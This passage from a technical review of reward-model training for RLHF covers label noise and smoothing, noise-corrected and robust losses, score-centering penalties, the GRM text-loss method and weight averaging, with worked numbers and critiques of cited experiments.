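Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, rewrite the smoothed loss as

smoothed loss = −log σ(m) + ε m

which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. The penalty weakens the upward pull on every margin by the same amount, ε. On a pair that the model already fits with a wide margin, the ordinary pull is tiny, so the penalty cancels it. On a mislabeled pair it changes much less. Suppose the model scores the better answer 2 points higher but the label is reversed, so that m = −2. The ordinary loss pulls toward the wrong label with a slope of 0.88, and the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 pulls with a slope of 0.78. Smoothing limits how far a model can go in memorizing a wrong label, but it hardly slows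 the start.

### What smoothing does to a preference rate

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B at a true rate p. With smoothing, a share p of the labels give A a target of 1 − ε and the rest give it a target of ε, so the average target is

(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) p

With ε = 0.1, this has the following effect on a pair that many people have compared:

| True preference rate | Margin without smoothing | Smoothed rate | Margin with smoothing |
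|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 |

Smoothing shrinks large margins the most, whereas dividing all the scores by a constant shrinks every margin by the same proportion. But smoothing cannot by itself reverse a wrong ranking, because it never moves a rate from one side of 50% to the other. In the earlier example of three answers, where a worthless answer won its only comparison, smoothing at ε = 0.1 cuts its lead over the best answer from infinity to 2.20, but best-of-n sampling would still choose the worthless answer.

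In a neural network, smoothing can change rankings indirectly, because all the pairs share the same weights. If training no longer pushes the margins of a few memorized pairs toward infinity, the model may fit other pairs better. The formula covers only one pair at a time, so experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Random errors change preference rates in exactly the same way as smoothing. If raters reverse a share ε of their labels at random, a true rate of p shows up in the data as ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Smoothing noisy labels therefore shrinks the margins a second time. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that undoes the first shrinkage instead. They wrote it for direct preference optimization and note that it also applies to reward models. With ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss −log σ(m), it is

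corrected loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Smoothing adds a share of the loss for the reversed label, whereas this formula subtracts it. The result is unbiased, meaning its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels. That average weights the formula's value for a correct label by 1 − ε and its value for a reversed label by ε. The terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, and the coefficients of ℓ(m) add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.

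Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies, random flips at rate ε multiply the bound on estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε) even with the correction. This factor is 1.25 at a 10% flip rate, 2 at 25% and 5 at 40%. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a factor of 2 takes four times as much data.

The corrected loss also makes the problem of growing margins worse. A little algebra turns it into

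corrected loss = −log σ(m) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] m

so it rewards wide margins where smoothing penalizes them. For a pair with a single label, the loss now falls without any lower limit as the margin grows. The unbiasedness holds on average over many labels, and most preference datasets have only one per pair. A developer who uses this loss therefore still needs early stopping or a limit on the scores.

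The formula also requires an error rate, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose people truly prefer A 90% of the time and reverse 10% of their labels by mistake, so A wins 82% of the comparisons in the data.

| Assumed error rate | Fitted preference rate | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.78 |
| 10% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 15% | 96% | 3.11 |
| 18% or more | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |

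It is safer to guess the noise rate too low than too high. An underestimate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which does little harm, but an overestimate exaggerates the margins. Once the guess reaches the share of comparisons that A lost, no finite margin fits.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, but the validation labels contain the same errors. Log loss on those labels tends to favor no correction, since it is lowest for a model that predicts how often each noisy label occurs. Accuracy is more reliable because a better model still scores higher on average when labels are flipped at random. With 10% of labels flipped, a model that is truly 80% accurate scores 74% on average.

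In experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF, the corrected loss held up better under added noise than ordinary or smoothed DPO. These experiments trained policies directly, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Iterative data smoothing

Smoothing and the corrected loss both treat every pair alike. Zhu and colleagues instead let the reward model adjust each label separately. Their method, iterative data smoothing, works as follows:

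1. Start with the original labels, so the preferred answer in each pair has a target of 1.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current targets.
3. Move each target toward the model's own prediction: new target = (1 − β) × old target + β × σ(m). Here β sets how far the targets move (it is unrelated to the KL penalty), and the neural network experiments used 0.7.
4. Restore the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, then repeat from step 2.

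If the model gives the labeled winner a probability of 95% after the first epoch, the new target is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.965. At 60%, the target is 0.72. At 20%, it is 0.44, which slightly favors the other answer, so unlike uniform smoothing, this method can reverse a label.

Zhu and colleagues explain the method by comparing how fast the scores and the targets change. For answers that people have compared many times, the scores reach sensible values before the targets have moved much. For answers with only one or two comparisons, the targets move toward 50% before the scores have moved far, so the model largely ignores those pairs. The argument requires β, the rate at which the targets change, to lie between the rates at which the scores change for these two groups of answers. With β = 0.7, less than 3% of the original label remains after three updates, so the theory is at best a loose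 guide to the neural network experiments.

They also prove that, in the simplified setting, the process has only one resting point, at which every target is 50% and all the answers score the same. If it ran forever, it would erase everything the model had learned. Iterative smoothing therefore also depends on early stopping, which the restored checkpoints help provide. A second version gives doubtful pairs less weight but leaves their labels unchanged. The true scores are a possible resting point for this version, but it overfit and did worse in preliminary experiments.

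The first experiment was a simulation with 10 or 20 possible answers, 60 comparisons and a single random seed. Ordinary training overfit, and so did a method that subtracts a penalty from the scores of rarely compared answers, while the test loss under iterative smoothing kept falling until it leveled off. The second experiment trained neural reward models on HH-RLHF prompts and answers, with new labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The test loss kept falling under iterative smoothing, and during policy optimization with PPO, the gold reward kept rising instead of falling as it did after ordinary training. On a dataset of summaries, the reward models differed little in loss or accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly.

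These results are encouraging but narrow. The labels were sampled from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the noise fell mostly on pairs with similar gold scores and did not reflect the carelessness or differences in taste of human raters. Softer targets also tend to produce a smaller spread of scores, so the same PPO settings may simply have moved the policies less. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would test this. The paper does not compare iterative smoothing with uniform smoothing, which is much simpler.

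Moving labels toward the model's own predictions can also reinforce its biases. If a reward model relies on length, as Singhal and colleagues' models did, iterative smoothing would push labels that favor a shorter answer toward the longer one.

### Using several reward models to find bad labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for wrong labels before the final training run. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and differing only in the order of the training data. They called the average of the ten margins for each pair its preference strength. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative preference strength, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the pair.

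The paper's example with the most negative average margin, −5.86, is a question about how to study for a test efficiently. The preferred answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer is a paragraph of reasonable advice.

To check the measure, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, in groups of 500 sorted by strength. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the weakest. They then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. On held-out pairs, the models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths made those pairs useful, which is good evidence that many of the labels were wrong.

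Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried three treatments. They reversed the weakest 10% of labels, smoothed the labels of pairs with negative strength, or added an adaptive margin, which changes the loss to

loss = −log σ(m − μ)

where μ is the pair's preference strength. (The printed formula places μ outside the sigmoid's logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably what they meant.) If μ is 3 and the current margin is 2, the pull toward a wider margin rises from 0.12 to 0.73. If μ is −2 and the current margin is 0, it falls from 0.50 to 0.12. The adaptive margin thus spreads out the scores on clear pairs and weakens the influence of suspect labels.

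The best treatment depended on the group of pairs. Both reversal and soft labels reduced the damage from the weakest tenth. On near ties, soft labels did almost nothing, and the adaptive margin helped slightly. On the strongest tenth, where training loss quickly fell toward zero while validation loss rose, soft labels helped considerably, and they helped more when combined with the margin. This last result fits the misallocated memorization that Verhoeven and colleagues later found.

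The researchers then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. Each figure comes from 100 prompts.

| Treatment | Harmful prompts: win / tie / loss | Helpful prompts: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels and margin | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Reversal and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 |
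| Reversal only | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Margin only | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 |

Treating the suspect labels made a large difference on prompts designed to elicit harm. On helpful prompts, even the best result, 28 wins against 16 losses, could be due to chance. The policy's KL divergence also grew steadily with the treatments that dealt with suspect labels, but rose sharply late in training with the ordinary reward model and the one that had only an adaptive margin. Those two models reached the highest accuracy on the original validation labels because they had fitted the noise, so a developer who chose a model by that accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

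Ten extra training runs take a lot of compute. A more serious problem is that models trained on the same data will probably all assign negative margins to minority opinions as readily as to mistakes. If most raters like long answers and some prefer short ones, all ten models may assign negative margins to the comparisons in which a rater chose the short answer. Reversing those labels would remove the minority's preferences from the data.

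### Soft labels from several annotators

Collecting several votes on each pair avoids this problem. If 7 of 10 people prefer answer A, the developer can use 0.7 as its target in place of a uniform 1 − ε:

loss = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

where q is the share of votes for A. The target margin is ln(q / (1 − q)), or 0.85 in this example. The result is the same as training on all ten votes separately and averaging the losses. A unanimous vote still has an infinite target margin, so a little uniform smoothing remains useful.

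*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) criticizes this loss because it forces the margin to zero when people are evenly split. It proposes −log σ((2q − 1) m) instead, which ignores evenly split pairs and gives more weight to clearer ones. In the paper's DPO experiments with soft labels from an AI judge, this alternative produced better policies. The criticism is weaker for a reward model, because it is useful for the model to learn that two answers deserve similar scores. The alternative also lets the margin grow without limit again for any pair with q above 0.5.

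Few datasets contain enough votes to measure q precisely. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating a rate between 30% and 70% to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 votes per pair, depending on the rate and the desired confidence, and conclude that the cost is unacceptable. This is probably too pessimistic, because a reward model averages over thousands of pairs and each vote share only has to be right on average. But with a fixed budget, collecting five votes per pair instead of one leaves a fifth as many pairs, and none of these studies tests whether that is worthwhile.

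### Filtering and smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Lin and colleagues filter the data instead. They train an initial reward model, use it to score both responses in each pair, and discard the pairs whose scores are closest. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. Its judgments matched the original label for 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest score differences, but for less than half of pairs in the fifth with the smallest.

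They report better policies after filtering, but the evidence for better reward models is hard to interpret. Their main measure, calibrated accuracy, is the accuracy predicted from a model's margins, so it can rise just because the model becomes more confident. The filter also ignores the sign of the difference, so it removes near ties but keeps pairs where the model scores the rejected response much higher, such as the one about studying for a test.

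Two newer studies support smoothing more directly. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a generative reward model on 400,000 pairs with label smoothing of ε = 0.1. The model reads both answers and predicts the letter of the better one. They call smoothing critical to the result, but they also pretrained the model on unlabeled answers, so the overall gains can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

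*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) has a closer comparison, for a reward model that judges generated music and was trained first on machine-made labels, then on human ones. With smoothing in the first stage, final accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.8% on musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the request. The choice of checkpoint also mattered less with smoothing, since accuracy stayed within about a point of 75.3% from 2,000 to 20,000 steps. However, the researchers introduced smoothing along with a limit of 1.5 epochs, so shorter training may explain part of the gain.

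*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects from adaptive margins. Its reward model scores how well a chatbot plays a fictional character. The margin μ depends on how much more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one under the model's own text predictor, so the method needs no extra reward models. The margin raised agreement with people on whether an answer fit the character's background from 62.2% to 67.4% for characters in the training data and from 50.8% to 62.6% for new ones. The gain on new characters is notable, but the baseline there was barely better than guessing, and the model had fewer than 5,000 expert-labeled training pairs for each quality it scored.

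Researchers usually test robustness by reversing a random share of the labels, a procedure that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as standard. Reward models withstand this well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on graded preferences scored 0.843 on the benchmark RewardBench with the original labels and 0.757 when half the labels were random. The formula for random errors predicts this robustness, because such errors move preference rates toward 50% but not past it.

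Human errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) analyzes an error rate that varies between examples and shows that wrong labels dominate the gradient where the rate is high. Suppose raters who cannot check a piece of code prefer a confident wrong answer 60% of the time. Smoothing at ε = 0.1 raises the correct answer's preference rate from 40% to only 42%, and the corrected loss lowers it to 37.5%, which makes the error worse. More votes from the same raters would not help either. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives some preference data from mixed sources more weight than the rest, but a developer still needs some trustworthy labels to decide which data deserve it.

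### Choosing a treatment

None of these studies compares uniform smoothing, the corrected loss, iterative smoothing and label reversal on the same human labels with the same amount of training, and then optimizes a policy against each resulting reward model. The choice among these methods therefore rests partly on the mathematics and partly on separate experiments with different baselines.

| Problem | Suitable treatment | Main risk |
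|---|---|---|
| Random errors, evenly spread | Light smoothing, or the corrected loss if the error rate is known | The corrected loss exaggerates margins if the assumed rate is too high |
| Errors concentrated in some pairs | Have experts relabel suspect pairs, or reverse their labels | Deleting minority preferences |
| Near ties | A target near 50%, or less weight | Losing the information that two answers are equally good |
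| Real disagreement | Vote shares, or separate scores for different groups | An average that suits nobody |
| Overconfidence on easy pairs | Uniform smoothing | Smaller scores, which call for a new KL penalty |

To find out which problem dominates, a developer can have five careful raters judge a random sample of 300 pairs, then rejudge some of them a week later. If the raters agree but the original label differs, the label was probably an error. If individual raters change their minds, the pair is probably a near tie. If each rater gives the same answer twice but the raters differ, the disagreement is real. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on a 10% error rate is about 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The developer can then use the relabeled pairs as a cleaner validation set.

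## Penalties on scores and internal representations

Even with better labels, the Bradley-Terry loss still favors ever wider margins, and it does nothing to preserve the general knowledge of language that a reward model gained in pretraining. Developers can address either problem by adding a second term to the loss, weighted by a coefficient.

### Weight decay, dropout and low-rank fine-tuning

Weight decay, one of the most common penalties in machine learning, shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. In a linear model, it prevents the unlimited weight growth that Soudry and colleagues described, because as the weights grow, the pull toward zero gets stronger and the pull of the loss gets weaker.

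Few researchers have measured the effect of weight decay on reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that it brought no improvement in a test on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A rough calculation suggests that the decay was too weak to matter. AdamW, the usual optimizer, multiplies the weights by 1 − (learning rate × decay coefficient) at each step. The learning rate chosen for the study was 1 × 10⁻⁶, and eight epochs on one of its datasets, with 8,677 pairs, took about 1,100 steps. Over those steps, even a decay coefficient of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.01%.

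A weight decay coefficient large enough to have a real effect could do harm. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) points out that weight decay treats zero as the most likely value of every weight. This is a poor assumption for a pretrained model, and weight decay can make the model forget what it learned earlier. Penalizing the distance from the pretrained weights instead avoids this problem.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) also restricts training, by freezing each original weight matrix and adding the product of two thin trainable matrices. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used rank 32, which for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 4.2 million. Weight decay also works better with LoRA, since shrinking the added matrices moves the model back toward its pretrained state.

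With LoRA, the validation loss of Yang and colleagues' reward models leveled off in the second epoch and did not improve in the third. When they updated all the weights, which they considered more prone to overfitting, they trained for only one epoch, but they did not compare the two approaches directly. LoRA does not prevent memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and their reward models still memorized pairs.

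Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal values during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Yang and colleagues applied 5% dropout to the added matrices, as did Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Neither group reports trying other rates, so their results don't show whether dropout helped. In a reward model, dropout has the drawback of adding noise to the margin between the two responses in a pair, because each response loses different random values.

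### Fixing the free constant in the scores

Because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, scores of 12 and 10 for a pair are as good as scores of 1 and −1. A common penalty removes this freedom by adding the squared sum of the two scores to the loss:

loss = −log σ(m) + λ (preferred score + rejected score)²

If c is the average of the two scores, the preferred score is c + m/2 and the rejected score is c − m/2. Their sum is 2c, so the penalty equals 4λc². At λ = 0.01, the penalty is 4.84 for scores of 12 and 10 and zero for scores of 1 and −1.

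The margin cancels out of the formula, so this penalty centers the scores but does not directly stop margins from growing. Scores of 100 and −100, for example, incur no penalty. A developer who wants to limit margins can instead use a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared scores, which equals λ(2c² + m²/2). For a pair with one certain label, the margin then settles at about 5.2 when λ is 0.001, 3.4 when λ is 0.01 and 1.6 when λ is 0.1.

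Centered scores are convenient in reinforcement learning because PPO trains a second network to predict the score, and that network would otherwise have to learn the offset first. They also make reward models easier to compare. But a score of zero does not mean the same quality on every prompt. If one prompt has two excellent answers in the training data and another has two terrible ones, the penalty pulls both pairs toward an average of zero.

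The evidence that centering improves accuracy is weak. *BaseReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for tasks that combine images and text, varied λ from 0 to 0.1 and then left the penalty out of its standard recipe. It also tested dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length to counter the bias toward long answers, but that did not improve performance either.

### Centering a whole batch

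*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the constraint to a batch of pairs at once. Its method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, pushes the sum of all scores in a batch toward zero. In its simplest form, such a penalty is λ times the square of that sum.

One pair's positive average can offset another's negative average, so this looks like a looser constraint than centering every pair. Over many random batches it is tighter than it looks. Suppose a batch contains n pairs, and the average score of a pair has mean μ and variance v across the dataset. The expected squared sum is

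4n²μ² + 4nv

The first term pulls the overall average toward zero. The second discourages pairs whose average is far from the rest. A pair of responses that score 20 and 5 incurs a large penalty unless other pairs in the batch balance it.

Hong and colleagues designed the method around a diagnosis of why reward models fail on new data. The score is the product of the final layer's weights, w, and the model's last internal representation of the response, h, known as the hidden state:

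score = w · h = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(angle between w and h)

A model can therefore widen a margin by turning the hidden states of good and bad answers in different directions, or just by making them longer. Hong and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training spreads out these lengths, or norms, and they call the excessive spread the main source of overoptimization. An unfamiliar answer with an unusually long hidden state could get an extreme score for reasons unrelated to its quality. The penalty counteracts such outliers and reduces the spread of the norms. It may also change other things in the network, so better results with the penalty do not prove that the norms caused the failures.

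They use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model's accuracy rises on familiar data while falling on unfamiliar data, which is closer to overfitting as defined earlier. To measure it, they labeled responses with a gold reward model and tested all four combinations of familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. The penalty improved on the baselines in all four. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of harder comparisons, it raised accuracy by more than 5% over plain Bradley-Terry training.

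In reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty shortened the policy's answers by 40% and raised its win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The policy was trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change that comparison, so centering alone cannot explain the gain. The penalty must have changed how the reward model scored answers relative to one another.

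### Keeping graded scores from diverging

Some datasets record how much better the preferred answer was, for example on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses these grades by learning thresholds that divide the possible margins into intervals, one for each grade. If a grade's interval runs from a lower threshold to an upper one, its probability is

σ(upper threshold − m) − σ(lower threshold − m)

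The scores can still grow, because the thresholds can grow with them and keep a wider margin in the correct interval. Suppose a grade's interval runs from 1 to 2 and the margin is 1.5, in the middle. The loss is 1.41. Doubling the margin and both thresholds lowers it to 0.77, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.27, although the model has learned nothing new. The researchers prove that if every training pair is already in its correct interval, scaling up the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, which approaches zero.

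The loss therefore includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. This penalty does not apply to the scores, and the interval for the highest grade still has no upper limit. But one network produces all the margins, so scaling them all up would push the margins for pairs with middle grades above their intervals.

With λ = 0, the thresholds and the gap between scores on held-out pairs kept growing during training. With λ at 0.1 or 1, the scores of preferred answers settled between about 0 and 2, and those of rejected answers between about −1 and −2. Values from 0.1 to 5 worked well. Lower values made training unstable, and very high values constrained the thresholds too much. At 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps. The scores were unreliable during these jumps, so the researchers excluded checkpoints from those periods.

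They also compared their graded model with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench. The graded model made 282 errors and the ordinary one 433. The average margin on an error was 0.50 for the graded model and 3.83 for the ordinary one, and the largest was less than 2.5 compared with about 20. The drop in errors is a real improvement, although it may come from the extra information in the grades as much as from the penalty. The smaller margins are harder to interpret, because the graded model's scores cover a smaller range. Dividing the ordinary model's scores by a constant would also have shrunk its error margins, but it would have made the same errors.

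### Giving paraphrases similar scores

*reWordBench* (2025) describes a penalty that, unlike the earlier ones, uses information about what the answers mean. During training, the reward model scores both an answer and a paraphrase of it, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two scores. This discourages the model from relying on a particular phrase or format, since doing so would make it score the paraphrase differently.

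With a strength of 10, this penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost when the Chat Hard examples in RewardBench were reworded. The model also became more robust to changes very different from paraphrasing, but not on safety examples, probably because the training data, HelpSteer2, contains few of them. When the researchers used the reward model for alignment, a language model judge preferred the results to those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases.

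The method requires a paraphrase of each training example and extra computation to score it. It can also fail by producing a reward model that gives every answer the same score. Such a model would be perfectly robust but could not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so researchers have to check accuracy on unchanged examples as well as robustness.

### Keeping the text-generation head

Yang and colleagues penalize changes to the reward model's hidden states. In an ordinary reward model, the new scoring layer, or head, starts with random weights. At the first update, the loss moves the hidden state of each preferred answer in the direction of those weights and that of each rejected answer in the opposite direction. Because the direction is random, this can damage useful features before the head has learned anything. Earlier research on image classifiers found that such damage hurts performance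 on unfamiliar data.

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with only 8,000 preference pairs that fits this explanation. They compared a reward model with frozen pretrained layers to one trained in the ordinary way. The ordinary model was more accurate on familiar data (66.1% versus 62.2%) but less accurate on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test set (65.1% versus 68.8%). HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so the gap there is about eight answers, and the two models did equally well on a second unfamiliar test set.

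Their method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the original output layer, the text head, next to the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

The text loss rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred response, so the hidden states must remain useful for generating text while they become useful for scoring. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of it. Two were based on DPO, and the third and simplest was

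text loss = −log σ(β × log probability of the preferred response)

with β = 0.1. This version cost the least and gave the most stable results.

The default α is 0.01, but the text term is larger than that suggests. If the preferred response has a log probability of −200, which is plausible for a few hundred words, the text loss is about 20. Its weighted value is then 0.2, compared with 0.69 for the reward loss of an untrained model. For long responses, the text loss is almost equal to 0.1 times the ordinary text-prediction loss. This explains why the ordinary loss worked about equally well in the paper's experiments with α at 0.001, a tenth of the default.

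#### Where the text loss comes from

Yang and colleagues arrive at the text loss by imagining an adversary. They start from an objective in which the reward model must fit the preference data while also keeping down the highest value that any policy could obtain from it, counting the usual KL penalty:

reward loss + γ × max over policies of (average score − β × KL)

The best policy for a given reward model multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting this formula expresses the score in terms of the policy's probabilities. The scores also have a free constant, which can be chosen so that the average score of preferred responses is zero. With that choice, the adversary's term becomes a loss that raises the policy's probability of the preferred responses.

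The derivation applies only to the policy implied by the reward model's scores. GRM replaces that policy with a separate text head that shares only the hidden states, so the derivation motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

Two further experiments suggest that the text loss helps because it preserves general features. In the first, Yang and colleagues computed the text loss on pretraining text, which contains no information about preferences. With 400,000 preference pairs, this worked about as well as using the preferred responses. With 40,000, it worked less well, but still better than ordinary training. In the second, they replaced the text head with a term that directly raised the scores of preferred responses. This helped slightly with the larger dataset and not at all with the smaller one.

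#### Results in policy optimization

To test GRM under optimization, Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They first used best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score of the chosen responses stopped rising and then fell once the KL divergence passed 4 (about 150 responses). It ended about 0.5 above its starting point, while with GRM it kept rising and reached about 1.5. Adaptive margins and three-model ensembles helped less.

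They then trained 2-billion-parameter policies with PPO. With the ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training, but with GRM it rose along with the proxy score. When they randomly reversed 25% of the training labels, the gold score under GRM still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterward. They also had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers to 100 prompts. Policies trained with GRM won 68 comparisons and lost 27 when the smaller reward model was used, and won 73 and lost 21 with the larger one.

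In one example, a beginner asks how to get a simple kite into the air in a light wind. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model describes the conversation, noting that "the human is looking for guidance", and suggests further research, while the policy trained with GRM gives step-by-step instructions.

The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Most developers use one, and it would have partly protected the ordinary reward models, so GRM's advantage in a normal setup is probably smaller. The gold model and the larger proxies also both started from Mistral 7B. GRM keeps a proxy close to its pretrained features, so this shared starting point might partly explain why the larger proxies agreed with the gold model. However, GRM also helped the smaller proxies, which started from Google's Gemma. Yang and colleagues did not test reward models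 with more than 10 billion parameters.

They report that label smoothing did especially badly in these experiments, with the gold score falling quickly under both best-of-n and PPO. However, the smoothed loss printed in their appendix uses the same margin in both terms, which reduces it to 0.8 times the ordinary loss. This may be a misprint, but if the code followed the formula, the experiment did not test label smoothing.

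### Training for the worst case

Mandal and colleagues change the weight of each training pair. They assume that future data will differ from the training data by up to some distance ρ, called the robustness radius, and they train the reward model to do well on the worst dataset within that distance:

minimize over reward models: max over datasets within ρ of the training data (average Bradley-Terry loss)

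They mainly measure distance by total variation, the share of the data that would have to change to turn one dataset into the other. For each batch, their algorithm finds the weights that maximize the loss within the radius, then uses them to update the model.

In a batch of 16 pairs, each pair normally has a weight of 1/16. With ρ = 0.2, the algorithm takes a total weight of 0.2 from the pairs with the lowest losses and adds it to the pair with the highest loss. The three easiest pairs no longer count, and the hardest counts 4.2 times as much as usual. With ρ = 1, the hardest pair determines the whole update.

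It is useful to ignore the easiest pairs, because ordinary training keeps widening their margins for no benefit. But concentrating on the hardest pair is risky, because a pair with a very high loss is often mislabeled. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 16 contains about three mislabeled pairs, and one of them will often get the extra weight.

The table shows average scores on RewardBench after training on 400,000 pairs. The Gemma figures are averages of five runs with their standard errors, and the Mistral figures have no error estimates.

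| Radius ρ | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 66.4 |

Mandal and colleagues call 0.2 the best choice. It has the highest average for Gemma, but ordinary training did best for Mistral. The gain for Gemma is 0.6 points, which is within measurement error. Elsewhere in the paper, two ordinary reward models with the same listed settings differed by just as much, scoring 73.6 and 73.0.

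The average also combines gains and losses. At ρ = 0.2, Gemma's score rose from 66.8 to 71.4 on reasoning but fell from 45.0 to 42.5 on difficult chat examples. In single runs, most of the reasoning gain came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why robust training should help with reasoning.

The collapse at larger radii is much clearer than the gain at small ones, but it does not happen in every run. One reward model trained with ρ = 0.4 scored 74.6, although the average of five runs was 61.0. A developer who tried this setting once could easily get a good result and fail to reproduce it.

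Mandal and colleagues also trained policies with a robust version of PPO. With ρ = 0.1, the policy's RewardBench score rose from 48.7 to 52.3 in a single run. They used the robust method for both the reward model and the policy, so it is unclear which of the two helped. The score measures whether the policy assigns a higher probability to the better of two existing answers, not the quality of the answers it writes.

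### Setting the strength of a penalty

Each of these methods has a setting that must be tuned. For GRM, both α = 0 and α = 0.1 gave worse results on unfamiliar data than values in between. A developer should therefore compare settings on unfamiliar data and repeat the best few with different random seeds.

| Method | What it penalizes | Setting to tune | Extra cost | Sign that it is too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
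| Weight decay | Large weights | Decay coefficient | Almost none | The model loses abilities from pretraining |
| Pair centering | Squared sum of a pair's two scores | λ, from 0 to 0.1 in *BaseReward* | Almost none | Margins shrink and accuracy falls |
| Batch centering | A batch's total score moving away from zero | Penalty coefficient | Almost none | Margins shrink and accuracy falls |
| Threshold penalty | Large thresholds between grades | λ, from 0.1 to 5 | Graded labels | The model confuses neighboring grades |
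| Paraphrase penalty | Different scores for the same meaning | Strength, 10 in *reWordBench* | Paraphrases, and computation to score them | Scores on all answers become similar |
| Text-generation loss | Hidden states that predict text poorly | α, 0.01 by default, or 0.001 with a linear reward head | A second output layer and more memory | Reward accuracy falls while text prediction stays good |
| Robust training | High loss on the hardest pairs | ρ, at most about 0.2 | A small optimization problem for each batch | Results vary widely between runs, then collapse |

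Penalties that shrink the scores, like label smoothing, call for a new KL coefficient, and a fair test compares policies at equal KL divergence.

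## Averaging the weights of several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and average their parameters into one model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced this technique for reward models in *WARM*, short for "weight averaged reward models".

### The WARM procedure

1. Start from one pretrained language model that has already learned the task by imitating good answers.
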